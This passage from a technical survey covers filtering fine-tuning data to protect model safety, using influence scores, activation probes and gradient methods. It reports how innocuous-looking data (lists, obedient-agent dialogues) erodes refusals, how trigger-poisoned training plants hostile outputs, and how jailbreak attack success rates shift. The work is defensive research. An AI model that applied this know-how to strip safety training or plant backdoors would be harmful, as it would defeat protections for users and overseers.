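Kowal and colleagues describe the low-compute scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. This description is stronger than their derivation supports, because the derivation sets no limit on the error each replacement introduces. The derivation is more useful as a list of what these scores leave out.

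### Filtering by direction

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong school arithmetic. Half of each dataset was harmless. A language model rated how evil or sycophantic the resulting models were on a 100-point scale. The researchers then removed the examples at one end of each ranking and trained again.

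For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The vector filter and the projection difference, which take less compute, beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the malicious answers the judge was used to detect. On arithmetic, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods. The derivation predicts this pattern. A wrong sum about hair clips isn't obviously malicious, so its activation need not lie far along the "evil" direction, regardless of how training on it affects the model's other answers.

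The results for sycophancy also fit, with the projection difference doing best on opinions and medical advice, ahead of Concept Influence. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, with a score of about 5, so it helped to subtract what the model would have said anyway. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse on both traits than the scores based on a direction, and the vector filter did well.

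Researchers can also use a ranking to make a model worse on purpose. Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of examples often produced models that were more evil than those trained on the whole set. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 for the full dataset and, according to a summary of the work by Kowal and colleagues, around 10 for the selected part. Half of the full set was harmless, which explains some of the difference.

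The choice of target substantially affects the rankings. In almost every case, the two low-compute scores agreed more closely with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions. Concept Influence's correlation with ordinary influence functions was only about 0.4 on three of the four datasets, even though both methods use the same Hessian and the same gradients of the training examples.

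On real data, the vector filter did best, even though it takes the least compute. Kowal and colleagues also ranked the English part of OpenAssistant, the collection of conversations that had raised a Qwen2 base model's evil score to 2.3. Training on all of it raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same MT-Bench score and an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when they kept very little data, though within the margin of error, and better when they kept more than 10%.

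Using a twentieth of the data without losing capability is useful whatever the reason, but the result is weaker as evidence about safety. The evil scores are all near the bottom of the scale and rose with the amount of training data, so a model trained on 5% of the collection would probably have scored below 2.3 however the researchers had chosen the examples. The toxic examples in OpenAssistant are also openly toxic, which makes them easier to find with a score that measures how malicious a text appears from the model's activations.

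All of these methods require the developer to know which concept to look for. Kowal and colleagues tested a method that doesn't in a small experiment. They trained a model with 33 million weights to write simple stories, and to print hostile messages whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then used crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but allow features to be compared between models, to find the features that this training had introduced. Ranking the training examples by their influence on those features separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones with an average precision of 0.946, compared with 0.5 for a random order. However, a hostile message repeated in half the training data is easy to find, and nobody has shown that the method works on a subtle change in a large model.

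### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

In most of these experiments, the researchers had planted the bad data themselves. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied a fault that nobody had planted. They used OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its weights from both before and after DPO. They noticed that during DPO the model had begun to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. When a user asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, the model refused both before and after DPO. When the user added "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier version still refused, but the later one complied 95% of the time.

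To measure this behavior, they took 120 requests of this form from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They sampled 100 answers to each and had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, grade them. The later version gave harmful answers much more often than the earlier one, but only when the request included the format instruction. The effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

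They then built a direction for the habit. Grok 4, another language model, wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers attached format instructions to them. They kept the 150 requests that only the later model answered harmfully, and only with the instruction attached. For each of these, they had the earlier model read both models' answers and subtracted its average activation on the refusal from its average activation on the harmful answer. The direction is the mean of the 150 differences. They call it a probe, though it is closer to the difference of means in the two-number example than to a trained classifier.

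Adding this direction to the earlier model's activations at layer 20 made the model comply with harmful requests, but almost only when a format instruction was present. This is good evidence that the direction captures this particular behavior, because a direction for a general tendency to do harm should have worked without the instruction.

Each training example was a preference pair, so they scored it by subtracting the activation on the rejected response from the activation on the accepted one. This amounts to a projection difference with the rejected response in place of the model's own. It suits DPO, which at the start of training pushes the model equally towards the accepted response and away from the rejected one. It also takes little compute, because both responses are already in the dataset.

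Goodfire ranks the pairs by cosine similarity with the direction instead of by projection. In the worked example, the activation differences (1, −0.5) and (1.5, 1) have cosine similarities of 0.18 and 0.94 with (0.6, 0.8). Both methods rank these two pairs in the same order, but they can disagree on others. A small difference of (0.06, 0.08) would score 1, the maximum, while a pair whose responses also differ greatly in length or style would score lower even if its projection is large.

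In the five pairs at the top of the ranking, the accepted response complied with a crude or sexual request and the rejected one refused. In the five at the bottom, the accepted response refused. Some of these requests are not dangerous, such as one near the top for a poem mocking a public figure's looks and one near the bottom for a sarcastic review of a children's programme. The ranking apparently sorts pairs more by whether they reward compliance or refusal than by how much harm the response would do.

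Xiao and Aranguri repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint after removing the highest-ranked pairs. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. At that size, the activation score did better than two other rankings, one based on the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity grades for the two responses, and the other on a version of LESS adapted to DPO, with the same 150 requests as its targets. But both of these did better than the activation score at the smallest size they tried, so a developer who can give up only a few thousand pairs might do better with a judge. The direction seems to have been less accurate at the very top of its ranking and more accurate further down, perhaps because many pairs that reward compliance are only mildly toxic, and a toxicity grade would miss them.

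Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the same 30,000 pairs, on the assumption that their labels were wrong, reduced the habit by 78%. One would expect swapping to have a larger effect, because removing a pair only stops it from pushing the model towards compliance, while swapping it pushes the model away from compliance. Swapping slightly lowered the model's score on school arithmetic, and the drop grew as more pairs were swapped. Both interventions also made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

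The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing whole sources. Twenty language models had written the responses in the dataset. For each of these models, the researchers counted how many of its accepted responses were in pairs near the top of the ranking. They then dropped every pair that contained a response from any of the four worst. Performance on arithmetic did not change significantly. This figure isn't comparable with the other two, for two reasons:

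- It probably took far more data. If the twenty models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would contain a response from at least one of any four, compared with the 8% that the researchers removed in the first experiment.
- Each way of ranking the pairs picked out a different four models, and the 84% belongs to the set that worked best. That set came from a variant of the score that compares each pair with all 150 differences separately and keeps the highest similarity.

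Goodfire estimates that scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, or 12 hours on one H100 chip. LESS took 128 hours, or about $320, and the judge cost $500. These figures leave out the cost of building the direction. That step sampled 100 answers from each of two models for 8,000 requests, with and without a format instruction, and GPT-5-mini graded all 3.2 million answers. The judge graded only 756,000 responses to score the training set directly. At the same price per answer, finding the 150 requests would have cost around $2,100, so the judge was probably the cheapest method overall for one dataset. LESS needs the same 150 requests, so it has the same added cost. The activation score becomes cheap when a developer reuses the direction on more data or already has examples of the behaviour.

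The same vectors can also help find a habit that nobody has described. Xiao and Aranguri took a random sample of ordinary prompts, computed the difference between the two models' answers to each, and compared it with the difference for each pair in a sample of the training data. Clustering the similarities revealed longer greetings, changes in formatting and a greater readiness to comply with harmful requests. Some of the training pairs linked to that last change rewarded compliance, but others rewarded refusal, the opposite of what the model learned. The clusters mixed the format-triggered habit with other harmful requests, and Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that clustering alone would have identified it.

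### Results on other models and behaviours

Olmo 3 showed a rise in harmful compliance similar to OLMo 2's. According to Ai2 (2026), which develops the OLMo models, Goodfire later traced part of this rise to pairs whose preferred response encouraged harmful compliance. The original method does not work on every habit. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used it to remove up to 60,000 pairs, but this barely reduced sycophancy in Olmo 3.

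Rosser and Lee also tried two activation scores on their mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations. One was a probe trained on synthetic answers that did or did not show the behaviour. The other, which Goodfire's work inspired, measured how far the activation on each example moved when the model went through fine-tuning, and compared this with the movement on prompts that elicit the behaviour. With half of the data removed, as before, the results were:

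| Method | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation movement | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97% | 0% |

The activation movement score found slightly less of the bad advice than EK-FAC did, but left half as much misalignment. It must have identified more damaging examples, as influence scores are meant to do.

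Removing examples with probes generally did no better than random removal at changing the broad habits that filtering by influence scores had barely changed. One probe greatly reduced the model's habit of citing ethical frameworks, but the retrained model had scarcely learned to behave as an assistant and scored low on every other habit too.

The exception was refusal, where probes and the language model judge both found examples whose removal made the model refuse less. The probes were much cheaper. Rosser and Lee also tested adding examples. A model trained only on coding problems did not learn to refuse, but adding the quarter of the examples that the probe or the judge had ranked highest for refusal restored the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri's success was also with refusal, so it gives little evidence of how well the method would work on other behaviours.

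### Measuring the change in activations

The weakest step in deriving the low-compute scores was assuming that a change on one text carries over equally to every other. We can instead measure part of this carryover by updating the model slightly and checking how its activations move. *TRACE* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such measurements to choose training data for a task, given a small set of task examples. After a short warm-up on part of the candidate data, it applies one training step on the task examples. It records the average activation on each text before and after that step, then selects the candidates whose activations moved in the same direction as those on the task examples.

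Two texts can have similar activations because they share a language or topic, but the update on the task examples may still change those activations differently. A candidate's score therefore depends on how the model responds to learning the task, which a plain comparison of activations cannot capture. The score is still an indirect measure, because it shows how learning the task changes the candidate's activations, while a developer wants to know whether training on the candidate would improve performance on the task.

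The method chose 5% of much the same pool that Xia and colleagues used for LESS. Llama-3.1-8B trained on that selection averaged 68.4 on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and multilingual question answering, compared with 65.1 for LESS and 66.3 for training on the whole pool. Most of the gain came from the multilingual test. The 68.4 was for layer 15, the best of the five layers in the published comparison. The other four scored between 67.0 and 67.5, about level with the 67.2 of MONA, a rival method that compares sparse autoencoder features without any update. When He, Li and their colleagues left out the step on the task examples, the average fell by 0.6 to 2.6 points at four of the layers and rose slightly at the other, so the measured movement usually helps. All three tests measure capability, and the paper reports no tests of the method on harmful data.

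## Examples that look harmless but weaken safety

Most of the data in these experiments had an identifiable fault, such as bad advice or a preference pair that rewards compliance. Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly weakens refusals even though these datasets contain very little data with such faults, so a developer has to find the responsible examples by their effect on the model.

### A definition by effect

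An example is safety-degrading if the model would be safer without it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, express this as a difference between two training runs:

harm of z = safety after training without z − safety after training with z

Both terms are averages over the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Researchers usually measure safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. If a model answers 20.1% of harmful requests after training on the whole dataset and 20% after training without z, z accounts for 0.1 percentage points of the attack success rate.

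Whether an example contains harmful content depends only on its text, but whether it weakens safety also depends on the model and the rest of the data. A conversation in which the assistant refuses to explain bomb-making contains a harmful request, but training on it normally makes the model safer. The ten conversations about an obedient agent contained nothing harmful, yet fine-tuning on them made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests it had previously refused.

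The effect of one example is usually too small to measure by retraining. Researchers therefore train one model on a group of examples that a method ranks highly and another on a random group of the same size, then compare the two models.

### Close to harm, far from refusal

He and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024. They took Alpaca and Dolly, removed explicitly harmful entries by keyword, and looked for the remaining examples that would do the most damage. Their reference data was ten harmful instructions about illegal activities, each with a compliant answer and a refusal. The score rewards an example for resembling the compliant answers and penalises it for resembling the refusals:

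score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Here g(z) is the example's gradient, computed on only the first ten tokens of the response and rescaled to length 1. The other two vectors are the average gradients of the compliant answers and of the refusals.

The subtraction removes what the two kinds of answer have in common, such as their topic. Suppose that example A has a dot product of 0.50 with the harmful average and 0.45 with the safe one, and that B has 0.30 and 0.05. A looks worse on the harmful average alone, but after the subtraction B looks worse, with a score of 0.25 to A's 0.05. When the ranking didn't use the refusals, the 100 Alpaca examples at the bottom did slightly more damage than the 100 at the top, with an attack success rate of 53.1% compared with 46.6%. With the refusals, the rates were 3.8% for the bottom and 66.5% for the top.

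The model in these tests was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answered none of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. The table gives its attack success rates after fine-tuning on 100 examples:

| How the 100 examples were chosen | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Gradient score with both references | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Activations closest to those of harmful examples | 71.0% | 31.8% |

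Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 65.8%, about the same as fine-tuning on the selected Alpaca examples. Comparing activations takes less compute, but it was less reliable. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it ranked the examples backwards. The top 100 led to an attack success rate of 18.3%, and the bottom 100 to 47.3%.

### Lists and arithmetic

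Of the 100 Alpaca examples with the highest gradient scores, 45 asked for a list. To test whether the format was responsible, He and colleagues took 100 random examples and rewrote only the responses as lists. Attack success rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The content had hardly changed, so the list format itself weakened safety, at least in a set made up entirely of lists. One possible reason is that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response, and a model that has learned to begin with "1." is less likely to begin with "I'm sorry".

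A set of lists is also unusually uniform, which may matter as much as the format. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by activation and drew 100 examples from a cluster of list questions. After training on these, the model gave unsafe answers to 56.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 40.7% after training on the 100 examples whose activations were closest to those of harmful data. They conclude that any narrow, repetitive set makes the model overfit and lose its safety training. Because their cluster consisted of lists, the result doesn't show whether uniformity or the list format caused the damage. If uniformity is the cause, a list does less damage when it is one of 50,000 varied examples than when the other 99 examples in the set are also lists.

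Results for arithmetic are more mixed. Training on 100 random mathematics examples from Alpaca raised attack success to 56.3%, and 100 random GSM8K problems raised it to 41.0%. But the 100 GSM8K problems with the lowest gradient scores gave only 19.4%, so the subject alone does not determine the effect. The model may also have learned less from these safer problems. Accuracy was 18.4% before fine-tuning, 21.0% after training on random problems and 19.2% after training on the safest ones, but these differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

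### Four later scores

Later methods keep the idea of a safe or harmful reference but measure different things:

| Method | What it measures | Reference data |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Whether fitting the example conflicts with fitting safe responses | Safe responses |
| LARF | Whether activations at safety-sensitive layers are closer to harmful answers or to refusals | Harmful instructions with both kinds of answer |
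| DataShield | How far the response moves activations along a compliance direction | 100 harmful prompts with both kinds of answer |
| GradShield | Whether a training step makes the model less inclined to begin a refusal | One harmful prompt |

SEAL, which Han Shen and colleagues introduced, learns a weight for every training example by bilevel optimisation, which places one optimisation inside another. The inner one trains the model on the weighted data, and the outer one adjusts the weights so that the resulting model has a low loss on safe responses:

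choose w to minimise L_safe(θ(w)), where θ(w) minimises w₁L(z₁, θ) + … + w_N L(z_N, θ)

SEAL avoids a full training run after each adjustment to the example weights by comparing two models during training. One balances safety with the task, and the other learns only the task. If the second model fits an example much better than the first, fitting that example probably conflicts with safety, so SEAL lowers the example's weight. The comparison uses the models' losses rather than their activations.

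LARF, by Hao Li and colleagues, first finds the layers that matter for refusal. It scales each layer up and down and counts how often the model then refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking for ways to kill time. It then compares each training example with reference answers of both kinds, using the layers where scaling changes the number of refusals most.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose the direction used in *DataShield* after studying how fine-tuning on harmless data changes Llama-3-8B. After fine-tuning, the model's activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but they had moved towards compliance. The compliance direction is the average activation on harmful answers minus the average on refusals. The researchers use the layer where these two groups are furthest apart along this direction, relative to the spread within each group. The score is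 a projection difference, but it uses the activation on the prompt's last token in place of the model's own response, so no response has to be generated.

Zhang and colleagues justify the substitute by showing that it correlates above 0.9 with a language model's ratings of compliance. But each point in that correlation is the average of a whole dataset, and many of the datasets contain only acceptances or only refusals. Ranking individual examples within Alpaca is harder because almost every response there complies.

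The better evidence is from retraining. Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from each dataset, removed the riskiest fifth according to each method and fine-tuned on the rest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had answered 11.0% of the requests in the DirectHarm4 test before fine-tuning, then gave these attack success rates:

| Filter | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 80.5% |
| Gradient score with both references | 52.0% | 71.5% |
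| SEAL | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| LARF | 39.5% | 50.3% |
| DataShield | 32.5% | 47.0% |

DataShield prevented more than half of the increase on Alpaca and about half on Dolly, but in both cases the model was still much less safe than the original. DataShield took half an hour to score 10,000 examples on one GPU. LARF took ten minutes and SEAL took 40 hours on two GPUs.

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) also tested SEAL and LARF in *DataShield*, which describes a different method from the other one called DataShield. When they fine-tuned Phi-3-medium on Alpaca, attack success was 62.0% without filtering, 59.1% after removing a random fifth of the data, 34.2% with SEAL, 26.3% with LARF and 17.2% with their own method. Their method replaces the single direction with 16 directions for harmful answers and 16 for refusals, and averages the scores from three models. In a test with Qwen3-4B and Dolly, using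 mean activations instead of the 16 directions raised attack success from 7.6% to 19.3%, which suggests that a single direction misses much of what matters for safety.

GradShield also uses gradients. It measures safety as the model's score for "I" as the first token of its reply to a harmful prompt, minus its score for "Sure". "I" usually begins a refusal and "Sure" a compliant answer. The method then takes the dot product of this measure's gradient and the gradient of the training example's loss. A positive product means that training on the example pushes the model towards "Sure". One harmful prompt is enough because scores from a single prompt correlated at 0.92 with the average from nine others.

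Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries from the SAMSum dataset with 100 conversations about an obedient agent. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the mixture, its attack success rate was 75%. Filtering the mixture with Llama Guard, a classifier that reads the text, lowered the rate to 53%, while GradShield lowered it to 1% without making the model's summaries worse. When openly harmful questions and answers replaced the conversations, GradShield lowered the rate from 98% to 1%, and Llama Guard did nearly as well, at 7%.

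These results concern planted data, which forms a separate group with high scores. When GradShield finds no such group, it removes examples that score more than two standard deviations above the mean, which is about 2% of them if the scores are normally distributed. That may be too few for a dataset like Alpaca, where removing a fifth of the examples still left considerable damage. The method also needs a safe model to compute its scores. When Hu and colleagues used models that had already trained on harmful data, the filter stopped working.

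### A million gradients in an hour

GradShield and the score from He and colleagues both need a gradient for every example, which has limited most tests to small datasets. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) made gradient scoring efficient enough to cover all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning collection. It builds on LoRIF, a method by Shuangqi Li and colleagues for storing gradients compactly.

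In a linear layer, the gradient is a sum over tokens of products between the incoming activations and the gradients at the layer's output. LoRIF shortens both to 32 numbers by random projection, so the layer's gradient becomes a 32-by-32 table of 1,024 numbers. It then approximates the table by the product of one column, u, and one row, v, which takes only 64 numbers to store. The similarity between two examples is

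(u₁ · u₂) × (v₁ · v₂), added up over the layers.

Suppose the first example has u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), and the second has u = (2, 0) and v = (1, 1). The dot product of the two u vectors is 2 and that of the two v vectors is 4, so the similarity is their product, 8. Multiplying the matching entries of the two full tables and adding the results gives the same answer, but using the dot products avoids building the tables.

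SimpleLoRIF, Reddy and colleagues' version of LoRIF, omits the correction for curvature and computes gradients only in the model's last four blocks, or layers. Since the backward pass starts at the output, it can stop after those four. The researchers chose four after a test on mathematics data, in which they used the gradients to predict which new problems a model would solve after training. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684, two gave 0.65, and six or eight added little. With this setup, Qwen 3 0.6B, a small model, processed all of Tulu 3 in 61 minutes on eight H100 chips.

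Before filtering anything, they tested whether gradients could link insecure code to the misaligned answers it causes. They took two models, a Qwen and a Mistral, that other researchers had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and collected misaligned answers from each. They then scored those 6,000 examples, and 6,000 matching examples of secure code, by how closely their gradients resembled those of the misaligned answers. The AUC for picking out the insecure code was 0.604 for the Qwen model and 0.865 for the Mistral model, compared with 0.552 and 0.431 for the same models before fine-tuning.

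The link therefore showed clearly in only one model, and only after fine-tuning had harmed it, which was too late to filter that model's data. The higher figure could also have arisen because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, since familiarity with a text may by itself change the gradients. Repeating the test on a model fine-tuned on the secure code would help show whether this is the cause.

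### SafeTulu

To build the filter, Reddy and colleagues took 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. They grouped the responses into clusters and removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples whose gradients were most similar to a cluster's average gradient. They call the remaining 80% SafeTulu.

They tested the trained models with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters which, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over three training runs:

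| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Judge's 20% removed | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is relative and refers to Qwen, where the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. SafeTulu also did best against ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches the harmful request gradually over several turns, though the gains were smaller, at 3 to 7 points.

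Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and medicine stayed about the same. Qwen's score for following instructions rose from 37.2% to 46.1%, but removing examples at random raised it to 45.2%, so the filter's choice of examples explains little of the gain. The rate at which the models refused harmless requests changed by less than four points, so they did not become safer by refusing everything.

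The judge, Qwen 3 8B, was a weak baseline. It rated every example from 0 to 5 using a rubric about suitability for general audiences, which covers profanity and financial advice without a disclaimer. It removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of the three mathematics subsets, and 15.5% of two others. The rates would be this similar if the judge gave nearly all of these examples the same score, because the procedure breaks ties at random. If so, the judge flagged only about 5% of Tulu 3, and nearly three-quarters of its removals were random.

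Results for Llama 3.2 1B with other amounts of data removed support this reading. Removing 5% gave 35.0% with gradients and 36.3% with the judge, which is within the margin of error. The judge did best at 10%, with 35.0%, while the gradient filter kept improving up to 20%. At 40%, even the gradient filter gave 39.0%, no better than no filtering. Gradients seem to find harmful influence that this judge misses, but a judge with a rubric about compliance would be a fairer test.

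Reddy and colleagues also looked for patterns in the data they had removed. In a subset called NuminaMath, where the model solves problems by writing Python and reading the output, examples with an error message were 1.71 times as likely to be removed as the subset's average example. Typically, the model's first attempt fails with something like a syntax error, and the model detects the error and continues. They suggest that failed tool calls are a neglected source of safety degradation.

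The evidence for this is weak. The filter removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath, so it removed about 13.5% of the examples with failed tool calls, less than the 20% it removed overall. A high score is also only a prediction, and showing that the failed tool calls meet the definition would require retraining without them. The same applies to word problems that carry quantities through a story, which the filter removed more often than algebra. All three mathematics subsets lost less than 20%, which fits poorly with He and colleagues' finding that mathematics was among the most damaging material in Alpaca.

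### What the scores depend on

The choice of reference set may explain part of that conflict. When He and colleagues replaced their examples of illegal activities with examples of hate speech, 32 of the top 100 selections were mathematics or unit conversion questions, whereas lists had dominated before. SafeTulu's reference set may similarly have affected which languages were filtered out. The filter removed English conversations more often than those in other languages, which surprised Reddy and colleagues because earlier work had linked non-English data to weaker safety. The simplest explanation is that the unsafe responses they compared against were in English.

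SafeTulu's reference set also contained no refusals. The filter removed about 40% of two subsets that pair harmful requests with safe answers, including plain refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't fulfill this request." The gradient methods in *DATE-LM* made the same mistake. The models still became safer, and SafeTulu did better on all four than He and colleagues' score, which does subtract refusals. But the two methods differ in several other ways, so this result does not show that refusals are useless as a reference.

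Different scores can also rate different kinds of examples as risky. The examples Zhang and colleagues scored as riskiest were mostly open questions and brainstorming with long answers, and the safest were classification and extracting facts from a passage. Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, removed mostly shorter examples in six of the eleven main Tulu 3 subsets. Removing long answers to open questions could make a general assistant less useful, and Zhang and colleagues evaluated only safety.

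Selections transfer only partly between models. He and colleagues chose examples by comparing activations in Llama-2-7B. These examples raised attack success 58 points above random selection in Llama-2-7B, but only 15 points in Gemma-7B. Wu and colleagues had four models each pick the riskiest fifth of Alpaca and of Dolly. They measured the overlap between two models' picks as the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. The average was 0.51 for Alpaca and 0.42 for Dolly, compared with 0.11 expected from random picks. The models therefore agreed on well over half of their picks, but the rank correlations were only 0.08 for Alpaca and 0.22 for Dolly.

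Scores from one model can still help curate data for another. SafeTulu's scores came from a model with 0.6 billion weights and helped one with 8 billion. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-medium on Dolly, attacks succeeded 64.5% of the time without filtering, 28.1% with LARF scores from other models, and 20.1% with Phi-3's own scores. But transfer can fail completely for the link between insecure code and misaligned answers. When Reddy and colleagues gave their fine-tuned Qwen model the Mistral model's answers as targets, the AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.247, so secure code usually ranked as more harmful than insecure code.

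### Choosing the safety data instead

All these filters remove data that the developer wanted to use. Hsiung and colleagues left the task data unchanged and used activations to choose the safety data that a model trains on first. They expected the effects of safety training to last longer if its examples did not resemble the later task.

They began with Llama-2 base models, which have no safety training, and a pool of 7,774 harmful prompts with safe answers. For each later task, they compared the final-layer activation of each safe answer's last token with those of the task examples. They then trained separate models on general conversations plus either the safety examples most similar to the task, the least similar ones, or a random selection, and fine-tuned each model on the task.

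In one test, researchers gave two versions of Llama-2-7B 1,000 safety examples each and then fine-tuned both on SAMSum. One version's safety examples were similar to the SAMSum data, and the other's were dissimilar. Before the SAMSum fine-tuning, both versions gave unsafe answers to about 21% of harmful prompts. Afterward, the share rose to 55.0% for the version with similar safety data and 47.7% for the one with dissimilar data. The gap was wider for Llama-2-13B with 5,000 safety examples, at 80.3% against 70.0%. Part of that gap probably existed before the SAMSum fine-tuning, because the 13B models with dissimilar safety data were already about six points safer on average.

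The amount of safety data mattered more than similarity. Using the whole pool instead of the 5,000 least similar examples lowered the 13B model's figure from 70.0% to 53.3%. A developer with a limited supply of safety data should use all of it. Similarity is more useful to a company that hosts several finished models, since it can compare a customer's data with each model's safety data and fine-tune the model whose safety data is least similar.

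## Disagreement between a probe and a label

Most fine-tuning data comes with a verdict of some kind, such as an annotator's choice between two responses. A probe gives a second verdict on the same example, and a conflict between the two can be informative even when neither is reliable alone. Its likely meaning depends on the other verdict:

| The probe disagrees with | Possible meaning | Act of curation |
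|---|---|---|
| A human or AI label | The label is wrong | Relabel the example |
| The model's own stated answer | The answer is a lie | Send it to a careful reviewer |
| A judge that reads only the text | The example has a property that the text hides | Give it more weight, or less if the property is harmful |
| Another probe | The example is unlike the data that the probes learned from | Set it aside |

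The probe may also simply be wrong, and its error rate determines whether a developer can act on the conflict without a further check.

### Relabelling and reviewing

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, 50 of them mislabelled, and a probe picks the better response 90% of the time, whether the label is right or wrong. The probe will disagree with 45 of the 50 wrong labels, but also with 95 of the 950 right ones. About two-thirds of the 140 labels it disagrees with are therefore correct.

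| What the developer does with the 140 pairs | Pairs in the dataset | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 50 |
| Swaps every label | 1,000 | 100 |
| Removes them | 860 | 5 |
| Has a careful reviewer check each one | 1,000 | 5 |

Swapping doubles the number of wrong labels because it has the same effect as replacing every label with the probe's prediction, which is wrong 10% of the time. Swapping helps only if the probe is more accurate than the labels. If 200 labels had been wrong, it would have halved the number to 100. Reviewing is efficient in either case. In the first case, the reviewer finds 45 wrong labels in 140 pairs, whereas 140 pairs drawn at random would contain about seven.

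The example assumes that the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. A probe trained on labels from the same annotators may have learned their biases, such as a preference for long answers, and would then miss many of the wrong labels those biases caused.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared removal and swapping on real preference data. They used reward models and text judges instead of probes, but the choice a developer faces is the same. In their best method, six reward models voted on every pair, and a pair counted as disputed if more than half of them preferred the rejected response. After training Llama-3-8B with DPO on each version of the data, they had another reward model score its answers:

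| Dataset | Original data | Disputed pairs removed | Disputed labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Using a reward model for the final scores may favour data that other reward models cleaned, but removal also beat swapping on all four datasets when GPT-4o compared the answers. Some of the disputed labels were correct, as in the example, and other pairs had faults that swapping can't repair, such as two harmful responses or a prompt that was only a greeting. Swapping worked better than removal in Goodfire's experiment with OLMo 2, but the goal there was to suppress one habit, which doesn't require the new labels to be correct.

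A developer can also leave the decision to the training procedure. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates how likely each label is to be right, swapped or close to a tie, and reinforces, reverses or neutralises the pair accordingly. It bases these estimates on the gap between the two responses in the DPO loss, so it needs no activations. *RE-PO* (2025) gives doubtful labels less weight. In one pair from a public dataset, the prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The preferred response gave the right number but continued with made-up problems, some of them answered wrongly. RE-PO assigned that label a confidence of 0.037.

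### Preference labels from a probe

If most response pairs have no label, a probe can supply one. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a linear probe on 500 labelled pairs, using the activation of each response's last token at layers near the middle of the model. They then used the probe to label 50,000 other pairs, choosing the response with the higher score in each.

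The probes agreed with human labels about 58–62% of the time on HH-RLHF and 75–80% of the time on Nectar, another preference dataset. Human annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF. When small models were asked for a verdict, their answers did not reflect the information the probes found. Qwen 3 0.6B was right about half the time on every dataset, which is about chance, while a probe on its activations reached 75% on Nectar. Qwen 3 14B, however, reached 90% on Nectar when asked directly, so developers who can run a larger judge may not need the probe.

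Probes have a clearer advantage when the intended users' preferences differ from those a judge learned in training. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries. A pretrained model's activations separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones, but the separation shrank or disappeared in the version its developers had aligned to other preferences. A probe for an under-represented group may therefore work better on a checkpoint from before alignment.

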